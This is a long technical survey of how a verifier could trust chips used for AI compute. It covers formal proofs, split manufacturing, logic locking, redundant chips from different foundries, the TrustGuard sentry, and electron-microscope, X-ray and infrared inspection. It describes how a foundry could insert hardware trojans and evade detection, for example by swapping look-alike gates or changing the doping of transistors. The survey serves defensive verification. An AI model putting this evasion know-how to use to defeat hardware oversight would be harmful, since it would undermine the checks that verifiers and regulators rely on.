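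Most circuits also contain registers, which carry values from one clock tick to the next. The software matches each register in one version with a register in the other. If all the pairs hold equal values when the chip starts, and a tick always turns equal values into equal values, the two versions will always agree. Engineers use the same kind of induction to prove other properties. For example, they can prove that a debugging port stays closed in normal use by showing that it is closed at start-up and that no single tick can open it. The proof often fails at first because the software also checks ticks that begin from states the real chip can never reach, so the engineers have to prove extra facts that rule these states out. A circuit with *n* one-bit registers has 2^*n* conceivable states, so the difficulty can grow very quickly with size.

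Engineers can chain such proofs from the hardware description to the network of gates, and from there to the layout. A verifier who repeats the comparisons with independent tools no longer has to trust the design software that did the conversions. But the chain ends at the layout file, so it can't show whether the foundry made that circuit or a different one. The proofs also don't cover anything the mathematical model omits, such as abnormal voltages or electrical emissions that leak a key. And a circuit that matches its specification can still be unsafe if the specification is wrong.

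Fixed-function logic is the easiest to verify. A circuit that computes one standard hash function has a specification of a few pages and repeats the same steps on every block of data. A programmable accelerator has to behave correctly for every program anyone might run on it, and its schedulers, memory controllers, network links and firmware all interact. Its arithmetic is easier to verify than its control logic, because the chip repeats the same multiplier thousands of times. Proofs of arithmetic units became common in the industry after 1994, when Intel had to replace Pentium processors that divided some numbers wrongly. The control logic is much harder. Zhang and colleagues note that the only processors anyone had secured with formal methods were simple and slow, and that features that make processors fast, such as executing instructions out of order, put them far beyond existing methods.

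*Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, a survey by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues (2025), also finds that methods applied before manufacture scale poorly and generally cannot deal with combinations of attacks. One tool it describes assesses whether deliberately induced faults could break a security property, but may miss new ways of inducing them. Tests on finished chips run at full speed, but engineers can observe little of what happens inside. Companies usually hire experts to try to break in, and the results depend heavily on those experts.

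Most of this research concerns GPUs. Islam and colleagues found little security research on TPUs and none yet on several chips built for language models, including Groq's. They also found no standard platform for testing accelerator security, since existing tools mainly measure performance and general correctness. Nvidia's H100 has a security block that produces attestations, but the same foundry makes that block and the rest of the die.

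### Open security chips

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip, which Google and several partners announced in 2019. The chip stores signing keys, checks a machine's firmware at startup, and produces attestations. It has a small processor and fixed-function blocks for encryption and hashing. The non-profit company lowRISC manages the project and publishes the hardware description and its tests, so outsiders can read the design, rerun the tests and attempt further proofs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed a similar open design, Caliptra, but as a block that chipmakers build into larger data-centre chips.

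A verifier who distrusts the leading-edge fab can have a separate security chip made at whichever mature-node foundry it prefers. But a Caliptra block inside an accelerator is made by the accelerator's own foundry, which could change the design even though it is published. Because nobody can yet prove that advanced silicon is free of such changes, Cankaya separates powerful hardware, which repeats computations, from minimal devices that only hash, compare or block data.

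An open design also usually leaves out the chip's memory blocks and analogue parts, such as voltage sensors and the noise source for random numbers, because these come from the manufacturer, which keeps their layouts private. A proof about the published logic has to assume that these parts behave as described.

To establish that a finished chip matches its published design, a verifier needs open designs and proofs to compare it with. Open designs and proofs also support attestation and limits on use, because both rely on a small block of logic working correctly. For now, they are realistic for a security chip or a simple checker, but not for a full accelerator. Checking whether the foundry followed the design still requires physical inspection or one of the following methods.

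### Splitting a chip between two foundries

A chip has transistors at the bottom and many layers of metal wiring above them, with wider wires towards the top. In split manufacturing, an untrusted leading-edge factory makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and a trusted factory adds the remaining layers. The untrusted factory doesn't see many of the connections between gates, and it can't finish extra chips for itself. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces the idea to a white paper that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities sent to DARPA, the US defence research agency, around 2006. IARPA, the equivalent agency for intelligence, later ran a programme that supported much of the research.

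The method has produced working chips. One team made 130 nm test chips with transistors from a GlobalFoundries plant in Singapore and upper wiring from IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont. Their small memory chips ran at the same clock frequency as conventionally made ones. Across several such demonstrations, Perez and Pagliarini report a performance loss of about 5 per cent and almost no faulty chips. GlobalFoundries took over IBM's plant in 2015, which put the trusted and untrusted foundries in this experiment under the same owner.

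A large gap between the two foundries' processes makes it difficult to split a chip's production between them. The trusted foundry's vertical connectors must land on wires that the other foundry has already made. If the smallest connector is 100 nm wide and needs a margin of 20 nm on each side, those wires must be at least 140 nm wide. The lowest wires on a leading-edge chip are far narrower, so a trusted foundry with a mature-node process can take over only near the top of the wiring stack.

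Splitting near the top hides much less. In one test circuit, a split at the eighth metal layer left only 1.2 per cent as many open connections as a split at the second, and the highest layers mostly distribute power. *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017) notes that splitting at the first metal layer may give good protection but requires state-of-the-art equipment at the trusted foundry. A verifier with such equipment would have much less need to split the chip.

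Researchers have also tested whether the untrusted foundry could work out the missing connections. Design software tends to place connected gates close together, so the visible half of the chip contains clues about the hidden half. Perez and Pagliarini collected the results, some of which appear below.

| Test | Gates in the circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3,513 | 94% of hidden connections recovered |
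| 2016 | 847,000 | at most 5.5% recovered |
| 2018 | 94,249 | 17% recovered |
| 2018, with machine learning | 847,000 | at most 2.6% recovered |
| 2019, with a logic solver | 94,249 | a circuit with the same function |

The tests split the circuits at different layers and assume the foundry knows different things, so only the broad pattern is meaningful. Small circuits are easy to reconstruct from their layout and large ones are hard, which is awkward for a verifier, whose trusted chips should be small. The 2019 result looks like the exception because it did not depend on the layout. But it used a type of solver that normally needs a working chip to check its guesses against, and the foundry doesn't have one until the first batch is complete.

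Low recovery rates are also less reassuring than they look, because they mostly measure whether a foundry could copy the chip, and inserting a useful trojan may require identifying only a few important gates. In the 2016 test, one method recovered less than 1 per cent of the connections outright, but its shortlist of candidates included the right one in 82 per cent of cases.

*Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, 2013) addresses trojans directly. It proposes moving selected wires to a separate layer of the chip, made by a trusted foundry, and defines a measure called k-security. A circuit is k-secure if an attacker who knows the complete gate network and sees the version without those wires cannot narrow any gate in the complete network down to fewer than *k* gates in the incomplete one. With *k* =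 8, an attacker who wants to alter the gate that grants access to a signing key faces eight candidates. Altering one at random hits the right gate one time in eight, while altering all eight makes the trojan larger and easier to find.

With k-security, the designer can publish the logic and keep only the assignment of gates to positions secret. Most research on split manufacturing does not allow for such an open design. Perez and Pagliarini argue that split manufacturing makes almost no sense if the foundry already has the gate network. For OpenTitan, anyone can generate a gate network from the published files.

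The number *k* cannot exceed the number of gates of the same type, so a rare gate stays conspicuous unless the designer adds copies or builds it from common ones. Each lifted wire takes a longer route, which increases the chip's area and reduces its speed. According to *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019), Li and colleagues reached higher levels of security by adding gates and wires, but Xu and colleagues questioned the guarantee after finding recognisable patterns in the physical layout. The definition compares networks of gates without considering where the gates are placed, so the layout must not reveal which gate is which.

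k-security also fits the covert adversary imperfectly. A foundry that alters the wrong gate has not necessarily exposed itself, because the trojan may simply never do anything. The deterrent comes from combining the uncertainty with inspection, which has a better chance of finding eight alterations than one. A foundry that only wants to sabotage the chip may not need to identify a particular gate at all.

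Designers can also disguise the layout by moving gates away from their usual neighbours or making different gates look alike. In one simulated adder, giving the cells uniform sizes and spacing increased the area by 55 per cent and reduced the clock frequency by 14 per cent. Randomising the spacing instead increased the area by 65 per cent but reduced the clock frequency by only 5 per cent.

Split manufacturing helps show that a chip matches its design, and it helps with chip accounting because the first foundry has no finished surplus chips to sell. Using it for a full accelerator looks unrealistic for now. Memory blocks typically use four or five metal layers, so splitting the chip at a lower layer would require the designer to rebuild them. Vendors of ready-made blocks often withhold the full layout, which makes those blocks hard to split. Memory is also so regular that a foundry can recognise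 it without the upper wires, and an accelerator consists largely of memory and repeated multipliers. A small security chip avoids some of these problems, but if a trusted mature-node foundry can make the whole chip, there is little reason to involve the other foundry.

Packaging offers a coarser way to divide a large accelerator. Many accelerators already place several dies on an interposer. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) suggests having a trusted plant make the interposer, so that the foundries supplying the dies cannot see how the dies connect. An *active* interposer contains transistors as well as wires. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes one with routers that carry all traffic between the dies, so that an untrusted die cannot pose as another. Mature nodes are good enough for these routers, so a trusted domestic factory can make them.

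An active interposer could therefore help enforce a limit on use, or record how much data moves between an accelerator's dies and its memory. It would not detect a die that returns a wrong number in a properly formed message. Inspecting this much traffic would also use power. Rubin reads its memory at 19.2 TB/s, and if routing and inspecting each bit took one picojoule, that stream alone would add about 150 W. Chip designers would have to include the active interposer in the original design, since an existing accelerator can't be fitted with a new one.

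### Locked circuits, filled gaps and FPGAs

Logic locking hides part of a circuit's function without requiring a second foundry. The designer inserts extra gates, each of which receives one bit of a secret key, and these gates corrupt the circuit's results unless the key is correct. After manufacture, a trusted party loads the key into protected memory on each chip. Surplus chips are useless without a key, so locking helps keep chips from appearing outside the official records. Locking adds at least one gate per key bit, plus the key memory and wiring.

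The main weakness of locking is that once chips are on sale, someone can work out the key by comparing the locked design with a working copy. Researchers have repeatedly recovered keys this way. Locking also conflicts with open design, because if the complete logic is public, a foundry can look for the key that makes the locked circuit equivalent to it. Even a secret key gives limited protection against trojans, because the foundry can still recognise standard parts such as the clock or the key memory.

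*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) combines locking with split manufacturing. The untrusted foundry makes the gates that receive the key, and the trusted foundry sets the key by wiring each one to a fixed 0 or 1. In tests on standard benchmark circuits, attempts to infer these bits from the layout did no better than random guessing, whether the split was at the fourth or the sixth metal layer. With a fourth-layer split, nearly 50 per cent of the reconstructed circuits' output bits were wrong, about the same as for random outputs. The error rate was lower with a sixth-layer split because fewer of the ordinary wires were hidden. The results are encouraging for a trusted foundry that can't make fine wiring, but the protection still depends on keeping the original logic secret.

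Another method takes away the space that a trojan needs. Designers cannot pack gates perfectly because the wires need room, so they normally put inactive filler cells in the gaps. A foundry could replace some of these cells with a trojan without disturbing the circuit. Self-testing fill instead puts working gates in the gaps and connects them into a test circuit, which is idle in normal use. In test mode, this circuit receives known inputs, and missing or altered fill should change its output.

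Xiao and colleagues developed a version for split chips, which Perez and Pagliarini describe. It connects the test gates to the real circuit so that a foundry has trouble telling them apart. It needed 158 extra cells for an encryption circuit with 1,559 gates (about 10 per cent) and 2,090 for one with 49,517 gates (about 4 per cent). These counts don't measure how many trojans the method would catch.

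The fill cannot detect a change that needs no free space. Zhang and colleagues mention a trojan by Becker and colleagues that could compromise Intel's random number generator by altering the electrical properties of existing transistors. A foundry might also make room by rearranging or shrinking the original gates, which leaves the fill intact. So self-testing fill only partly supports the claim that a chip matches its design. The number of cells it needs should be tolerable even for an accelerator's logic, but the fill doesn't protect the accelerator's densely packed memory, and every ready-made block would need its own fill. Self-testing fill is more practical on a small chip whose designer controls the whole layout.

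An FPGA is an array of small configurable logic cells with switchable wires between them. The user sets the cells and switches by loading a file after the chip is made, so the foundry doesn't know the chip's final function when it makes it. To design a trojan that interferes with a particular hash circuit, an attacker would have to predict where each part of that circuit will go. Users can make this harder by placing the design differently on each device, and by buying devices from ordinary stock so that nobody knows which ones a verifier will receive.

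The foundry does know the fixed parts, however, including the circuit that loads the configuration, the input and output pins, and any built-in processors or memory. A trojan in these parts could disable the chip or leak data even if the foundry doesn't know the user's design. The verifier must also trust the software that produces the configuration file, unless they can check its output independently. Reading the configuration back from the chip helps only if the read-back circuit outputs it accurately.

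Because an FPGA is reconfigurable, it commonly needs tens of times the area of a dedicated circuit on the same node for general logic, and it runs several times more slowly. Using FPGAs in place of an accelerator would add these drawbacks to those of older nodes. The extra area and lower speed matter much less for small fixed functions, and Cankaya proposes FPGA devices that run no software for the network taps that record a data centre's traffic. An FPGA makes targeted alteration difficult, which reasonably supports the claim that a small device performs its published function but does not prove that the silicon is unaltered.

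### Comparing chips from different foundries

All these methods try to make one chip trustworthy. A verifier can instead have two foundries make chips with the same function, give both chips the same inputs and compare the outputs. A trojan that changes a result in only one chip will cause a mismatch. The verifier then has to trust only the comparison circuit and the wiring around it. The comparison circuit just tests whether two numbers are equal, so it is among the easiest useful circuits to verify formally.

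Comparison fails if both foundries insert trojans that produce the same wrong answer at the same time. Suppose each foundry independently has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, and compromised foundries always coordinate. If the verifier accepts only unanimous results, the chance that a false result passes is 1 per cent with two foundries and 0.1 per cent with three. With a majority vote among three, the chance is 2.8 per cent, because any two compromised foundries can outvote the third. But a majority vote prevents a single bad chip from stopping the system. If results must be unanimous, one compromised foundry can stop the system, and the chance that at least one of the three is compromised is 27 per cent.

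The value of comparing chips from different foundries depends mainly on the chips being compromised independently. If all three chips contain the same licensed block, and there is a 5 per cent chance that its vendor hid a trojan in it, the failure rate is at least 5 per cent however many foundries take part. The verifier therefore needs different designs, design tools and suppliers as well as different factories. A common owner or government would also undermine the comparison. Foundries in rival countries have less reason to collude, which is why some proposals for agreements between states have each side check the other's outputs.

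Comparing two chips' outputs supports the claim that a result came from the declared computation. It doesn't show that either chip matches its published design, because a trojan can stay dormant or leak secrets while every output is right. Zhang and colleagues note that building systems from redundant components is costly, so it has mainly appealed to users such as aircraft makers and the military. Two or three copies of a small security chip are affordable, but few firms can make a second full accelerator of comparable speed. Different accelerator designs may also round numbers differently, which produces harmless mismatches.

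SAFER PATH, an architecture that Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby proposed in 2012, extends this idea to secrecy. It divides a program and its data into fragments and distributes them among several untrusted processors, so that none of them receives the whole. Other processors repeat each fragment, and a small trusted part compares the results by voting. A trojan in one processor therefore cannot change the final answer or read the complete data. If enough of the processors collude, they can outvote the rest or reassemble the fragments.

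This arrangement also supports the claim about results, and it can keep running after one processor fails. It suits modest programs on ordinary processors but would be a poor match for AI models. The trusted part has to distribute every fragment and collect every result, while an accelerator moves trillions of bytes a second. Replication would also at least double the number of accelerators needed.

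### A sentry for an untrusted processor

Zhang and colleagues took a different approach. They assumed that a processor may misbehave and designed TrustGuard to stop the consequences from leaving the machine. They argue that serious harm usually requires communication with the outside world, so a verifier can ignore internal errors that never affect an output. TrustGuard puts a small trusted chip called the Sentry on the only path between the computer and its external connections. Everything else in the machine, including the processor and memory, is untrusted.

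The processor runs a program at full speed and sends the Sentry a record of each instruction's result and any data the instruction read from memory. The Sentry repeats each instruction and compares the results. It can check several instructions at once, even when one depends on another, because the record already contains the values they need. If the processor supplies a false value, the instruction that should have produced it will fail its check. Cryptographic codes, organised in a tree whose top value stays in the Sentry, reveal any tampering with memory. The Sentry holds each output until all the checks it depends on are complete.

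Zhang and colleagues simulated a 2 GHz ARM processor with different versions of the Sentry. The last column gives the average slowdown across 15 benchmark programs.

| Sentry clock | Instructions checked at once | Link to the processor | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GHz | 2 | 16 GB/s | 41.6% |
| 1 GHz | 4 | 16 GB/s | 16.8% |
| 1 GHz | 8 | 16 GB/s | 15.2% |
| 500 MHz | 8 | 16 GB/s | 18.3% |
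| 1 GHz | 8 | 8 GB/s | 27.9% |
| 1 GHz | 8 | 32 GB/s | 14.2% |

The paper's headline loss of less than 15 per cent required the fastest link. Halving the Sentry's clock speed adds about three percentage points to the loss, while halving the link's bandwidth adds nearly 13. This is good news for mature nodes, because a slow chip with enough connections can keep up with a much faster processor. Energy use rose by 41 per cent, whereas a second full processor would have added at least 100 per cent. The Sentry itself used about a fifth as much energy as the original processor.

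The Sentry's simplicity is the main reason to trust it. The prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware description code, 1,636 of them for floating-point arithmetic. Leon3, a simple processor that executes instructions in order, took 7,270, and three faster designs took 15,450 to 22,827. Line counts are a rough guide to complexity, particularly since the designs use different languages. The prototype implements the RISC-V instruction set, while the simulation used ARM, so the size and speed figures describe different versions of the Sentry.

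Zhang and colleagues suggest that a user could formally verify the Sentry, supervise its manufacture, or buy it from several suppliers. They ran the prototype on a 28 nm FPGA, so it doesn't need a leading-edge fab. Researchers have taken only the first steps towards a complete machine-checked proof, which would be a larger task than you would expect from the Sentry's line count because it has to cover how the Sentry and the processor stay synchronised as well as the Sentry's own logic.

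TrustGuard supports the claim that a result came from the declared computation, and it can enforce one type of limit by letting only programs signed by an approved authority send anything out. It doesn't give a complete record of workloads, because it can miss computations whose results never leave the machine. It also can't force the processor to keep working, and a processor could still leak information through the timing of permitted outputs. Users must still deal with bugs in the approved software themselves.

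The original design assumes that the adversary has no physical access to the Sentry or to the gap it guards. If the prover owns the data centre, that assumption fails unless the verifier also secures the site. The processor must also send detailed records in a format that the Sentry can read, so an operator could not add TrustGuard to accelerators it already owns.

Even a purpose-built accelerator would overwhelm a Sentry of this type. The prototype protects one processor core, and Zhang and colleagues judge that giving each core of a larger processor its own Sentry would require infeasible bandwidth. If Rubin ran at its peak rate and sent one byte of records for every thousand operations, it would send 17.5 TB/s, nearly as much as its memory bandwidth. TrustGuard is therefore much better suited to auxiliary processors, such as those that control a data centre's locks or compile its logs,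 than to accelerators.

Zhang and colleagues propose to reduce the load by checking less of the program. For some problems, an answer is much easier to check than to find. A program that searches for values satisfying thousands of logical conditions may run for hours, but a much shorter program can confirm that the values work. The Sentry would then check only the short program, and the untrusted processor could search by any method. *Inspiring trust in outsourced integrated circuit fabrication* describes a related design, which Garg calls verifiable ASICs, that uses a second chip from a trusted low-end foundry. The fast chip supplies a cryptographic proof with each result, and the slower, trusted chip checks the proof without repeating the computation.

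## Inspecting finished chips

A Sentry or a proof-checking chip can be trusted only if the foundry built it as designed, and a verifier has to inspect finished chips to find out. The most informative methods destroy the chips they examine, while the others show less detail or cover only a tiny area.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

The laboratory first removes the package to expose the die. An electron microscope can image only surfaces, so technicians grind or etch away material until they reach the layer they want. If they start from the front, they image and remove the wiring one layer at a time. It is cheaper to start from the back, remove the silicon beneath the transistors and image the transistor layer from below. These images show which gates the chip contains, but not how the upper wiring connects them, so a complete comparison also requires imaging the wiring from the front,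 which is slower.

Software stitches the overlapping images together and aligns them with the design's layout file. Most digital designs consist of standard cells, which are ready-made gates from the foundry's library, and the file gives the type and position of each one. The software cuts out the image of each cell and compares it with an image of the type named in the file. The most useful features are the vias, vertical metal plugs that connect the transistors to the wiring and appear as bright dots. If a cell matches poorly, the software flags it, and a person decides whether the cause is dirt, a stitching error or a different gate.

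Puschner and colleagues (2023) tested this method on four chips. They did not have a foundry make altered chips. Instead, they altered the layout files of ordinary ones, so that some gates in the silicon no longer matched the file, and then searched for the mismatches. Dorschel and colleagues, who re-analysed the images in 2026 with new software, list the results for swapped gates:

| Node | Swaps found | Swaps missed | False alarms | False alarms with the 2026 software |
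|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 3 | 343 | 91 |

The 2026 software found all 24 swaps. This is a good result, but six swaps per chip is a small test. A method with a true detection rate of 61 per cent would find all six swaps on a chip about one time in 20.

The three misses at 28 nm could have come from blurry images or from gates that look alike. To separate these causes, Dorschel and colleagues averaged up to 50 copies of each type of gate, which removed most of the noise. They then compared pairs of gates that have the same width but do different things, and scored each pair by the share of vias that line up. A pair in which 12 of 16 vias match, for example, scores 0.75. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older processes and 0.50 at 28 nm, so the newer gates really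 are harder to tell apart.

A few pairs of gates have identical via patterns: five at 28 nm, one at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. Nearly all consist of a gate and its logical opposite, such as one that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. Sharper images of the vias would not distinguish the two gates in such a pair. None of the original 24 swaps fully exploited these pairs, so the 2026 software's perfect score is weak evidence that it would catch an attacker who chooses gates carefully. Dorschel and colleagues showed, in a processor design they did not manufacture, that a handful of such swaps could disable the checks that keep ordinary programs from accessing protected data.

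As a defence, a designer can forbid the design software to use any gate that has a look-alike. At 28 nm, this ruled out nine types of gate and increased the test design's area by only 0.013 per cent, its delay by 0.047 per cent and its power by 0.022 per cent. A foundry could still insert one of the forbidden gates, but it would not look like the gate it replaced.

False alarms add work more than they weaken security. The new software did badly at 65 nm because it misidentified bright specks in the images as vias. The original method worked well on those images, so it makes sense to run both. The analysis needs little computing power. For the 28 nm chip, an ordinary laptop took about 20 hours to locate the vias and an hour to search for swaps. The main expense is preparing and imaging the chip, which takes costly equipment and many hours of an operator's time.

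### How many chips to destroy

This inspection destroys the chip, so the verifier has to inspect a random sample and use it to draw conclusions about the remaining chips. To be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of a very large delivery is altered, the verifier would need to inspect 299 chips and find no alterations. A smaller delivery requires fewer, because the same chip can't be sampled twice.

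In a delivery of 1,000 chips, 1 per cent means ten altered ones. If the verifier destroys *n* chips, the probability that it picks none of the ten is

C(990, n) / C(1000, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This falls below 5 per cent when *n* reaches 258. The verifier would lose more than a quarter of its chips, and the 742 survivors could still include as many as nine altered ones. For a delivery of 10,000, the sample is 294 chips, which is a much smaller sacrifice.

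These figures assume that every inspection of an altered chip finds the alteration. If an inspection finds it only half the time, as the original method did with individual swaps at 28 nm, the verifier has to destroy about 517 of the 1,000 chips. This number also assumes that the misses are random, for example because noise obscured a different part of each image, whereas every inspection would miss a swap between two gates that look identical.

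Inspecting 294 chips would also leave people with about 100,000 false alarms to review, at 343 per chip. The 2026 software would reduce this to about 27,000.

If a foundry altered every chip in the same way, one good inspection would be enough to detect the change. Large samples help catch a foundry that altered only a few chips. Destructive inspection is therefore a reasonable way to check a large order of cheap security chips.

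### X-ray imaging

X-rays pass through a whole chip, so in principle they can show its wiring without destroying it. But no existing lens can focus X-rays sharply enough to resolve the smallest wires. Ptychography gets around this by moving the chip through the beam in tiny, overlapping steps and recording the pattern of scattered X-rays at each one. An algorithm then works out which structure would produce all these patterns. Repeating the process from many angles gives a three-dimensional image. The main experiments have used a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator the size of a large building.

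In 2017 researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute used X-rays to image part of an Intel processor made on a 22 nm process. The images had a resolution of 14.6 nm in a sample about 10 µm across, according to *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution*. The X-rays did not destroy the sample, but the researchers had to cut it out of the chip so that the beam could reach it from every side.

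Two years later they tilted the axis of rotation, which let them mount a full chip, as the Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* explains. They began with a coarse scan of a 16 nm chip, then zoomed in on a smaller region. *Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) gives the time each scan took.

The institute set the current record of 4 nm in 2024, on a chip from a 7 nm process. Its researchers had noticed that shorter exposures gave sharper patterns, which meant that the X-ray beam was wobbling. They therefore took many short exposures at each position, used software to group those in which the beam had been in the same place, and added up each group. They again cut out a sample, which was less than 5 µm across, according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that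 collecting the data took 40 hours.

The last column of this table shows how long each scan would take to cover one square millimetre at the same rate:

| Experiment | Process | Resolution | Region | Time | Time for 1 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, coarse scan | 16 nm | 500 nm | 300 × 300 µm | 30 hours | 14 days |
| 2019, fine scan | 16 nm | 19 nm | 40 µm across | 60 hours | 5.4 years |
| 2024 | 7 nm | 4 nm | under 5 µm across | 40 hours | over 230 years |

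At the rate of the 2019 fine scan, scanning an 800 mm² accelerator die would take more than 4,000 years. Brighter X-ray sources will make scans much faster. Physics Today reports that an upgrade to the Swiss synchrotron could in theory reduce the 40 hours to one. In 2020 Holler and colleagues estimated that several improvements together could provide 10,000 times as many usable X-rays, enough to scan a square millimetre at a resolution of 50 nm in under 30 hours. At that rate, a 4 mm² security chip would take five days. The resolution would probably be good enough for the wiring of a 90 nm chip. An 800 mm² die would still take 2.7 years, and 50 nm is too coarse for the finest wires on a leading-edge chip.

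Progress since 2024 has been slower than these estimates might suggest. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) still gives 4 nm as the resolution Holler's group has reached. In the most recent experiment, *BeST* (2026), researchers at a synchrotron in Hamburg scanned a region of a commercial microcontroller made on a 40 nm process. This is the sort of chip a verifier might want to inspect, but the researchers thinned it from the back before scanning it.

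Some researchers hope to save time by using what they already know about chips. Aidukas and colleagues plan to use the fact that chips consist of flat layers, which would also lower the radiation dose and the damage it causes. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* uses the regular geometry of circuits to reconstruct them from fewer measurements. This is sensible for finding manufacturing faults, but an algorithm that fills gaps in the data with what a circuit normally looks like might also leave out a small malicious change. A verifier would have to test the algorithm on deliberately altered samples before relying on it.

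Software can then compare the image with the layout. Holler and colleagues tested this on the lowest wiring layer of the 16 nm chip. They confirmed that the connections in one part of the image matched the design. When they replaced a small patch of the design file with a false pattern, their software found the discrepancy. The software has to compare connections more than exact shapes, because manufactured wires can differ considerably from those in the design file.

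Smaller X-ray instruments would remove the need for a synchrotron. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) imaged a region of a 130 nm chip without cutting it out. However, the X-rays came from a platinum layer they had made on the wafer itself, so the method does not work on a chip straight from a supplier. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that scanning one region with an older detector had taken about 240 hours, and that the semiconductor industry still has no great option for fast, non-destructive, in-house imaging at resolutions below 500 nm.

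Huang (2023) points out in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* that a chip sent to a synchrotron passes through many strangers' hands on the way there and back, and that any of them could replace it. He wanted a method that owners could use on a chip already soldered into their own device.

### Infrared inspection

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nm. Ordinary camera sensors can detect a little of this infrared light without the filter that normally blocks it. Huang shines 1,070 nm light at the back of the chip. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the lowest metal layer and returns to the camera. An exposure takes several seconds. Huang used a modified consumer camera, whereas earlier researchers had obtained similar images with a laser-scanning tool that costs roughly a million dollars.

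The wavelength of the light limits how much detail IRIS can show. Huang's sharpest image, of a 55 nm chip, has pixels 1.13 µm wide, which he considers close to the limit. A logic gate on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 µm tall, so IRIS cannot identify single gates. It can show the number and position of the main blocks, such as memories and input circuits, and parts of the circuitry that reads each row of a memory. Even on processes below 10 nm, Huang expects that he could measure the size of a memory to within a few rows or columns.

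Inspection is useful against large trojans. Many self-tests are vulnerable to a trojan that recognises the test and supplies the expected answers, but such a trojan needs extra circuitry. A demanding enough self-test makes that circuitry large enough to see. Huang suggests a test that mixes data from the chip's normal operation into a checksum. To fake the checksum, a trojan would have to track the same data, which takes space. He roughly calculates that a few bits of this data would be enough on a 28 nm chip, because faking them would alter several square micrometres. Smaller nodes would need more bits. He has not demonstrated this on an altered chip, and a designer might also need timing tests to stop an attacker from spreading the extra gates thinly across the chip.

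IRIS works only when the back of the silicon is exposed. Two common types of package leave it exposed, and in one of them the silicon usually comes already thinned and polished. Some of the newest processes put power wiring on the back of the die, where it would block the view. A published design also helps, because the owner then knows what the chip should contain.

IRIS can examine every chip that a verifier installs. Electron microscopes reveal far more about each chip sampled, but they destroy it in the process, so they provide only indirect evidence about the remaining chips. The two methods complement each other well for a small security chip, but on an accelerator with an 800 mm² die, a change of several square micrometres would be extremely hard to notice.

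### Comparing electrical measurements

A trojan's gates draw a little current even when they are inactive. They can also slow signals on the wires they connect to and change the chip's electromagnetic emissions. A tester can look for these effects by running the same inputs on a suspect chip and a reference chip and comparing the measurements. This is quick and cheap, and it leaves the chip intact.

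A trojan can be hard to detect because even chips without trojans differ from one another. If a chip has a million similar gates and a trojan adds 100, the idle current rises by about 0.01 per cent. If the idle current of trojan-free chips varies by 5 per cent, the difference between two of them can be 500 times as large as the trojan's effect. Repeating the measurement reduces instrument noise but not the variation between chips. Measuring emissions from one small area at a time helps, because the same 100 gates would add 1 per cent to the current of an area with 10,000 gates. A trojan that swaps one gate for another adds no gates, and Dorschel and colleagues assume that such a change would be hard to find with electrical tests.

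The tester also needs to know that the reference chip is unaltered. If the foundry has altered every chip, any chip the tester picks as the reference will match the others. The tester could compare the chips with a simulation of the design instead, but the simulation would need transistor models accurate enough to reveal a tiny difference, and those models usually come from the foundry.

The verifier can get a better reference by combining electrical tests with destructive inspection. It measures every chip in the delivery, then destroys a random sample and compares it with the layout. If the sample matches, its measurements show how unmodified chips behave, and the verifier can look for outliers among the remaining chips. This extends the inspection's results to chips that stay in use, but only for changes large enough to measure. The variation between chips makes this comparison difficult,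 but it can also serve as a fingerprint for identifying individual GPUs.

### Changes that leave the layout intact

Manufacturers add traces of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts electricity, a step called doping. The trojan by Becker and colleagues (2013) changes only the doping of some transistors, so every shape in the circuit stays the same. Huang thinks such changes are invisible to most forms of inspection, including electron microscopy, X-ray ptychography and his own method.

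This is too pessimistic about electron microscopy. Dorschel and colleagues cite work by Sugawara and colleagues (2014) that used an electron microscope to make differences in doping visible, so a verifier who knows where to look should be able to find changes like Becker's. Dorschel and colleagues expect good images of this kind to be costly and difficult to obtain across an entire die. Holler and colleagues also note that X-ray fluorescence, in which atoms struck by X-rays emit radiation characteristic of their element, can detect the elements used for doping. They propose using it to identify types of transistor, which would not be enough to find a trojan.

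For now, a verifier could reserve these methods for the blocks where a subtle change would do the most harm, such as a security chip's random number generator.

### Which chips a verifier can inspect today

Destructive inspection is already practical for small digital chips at 90, 65 and 40 nm, provided the verifier has the layout file, a suitable laboratory and enough chips to spare. It also looks practical at 28 nm if the designer avoids gates that look like other gates, although the evidence comes from a single chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect their software to work on newer processes as long as the vias remain clearly visible, but they also expect more gates to resemble one another. X-ray images have shown the wiring of 22, 16 and 7 nm chips, but only in regions far smaller than a complete security chip.

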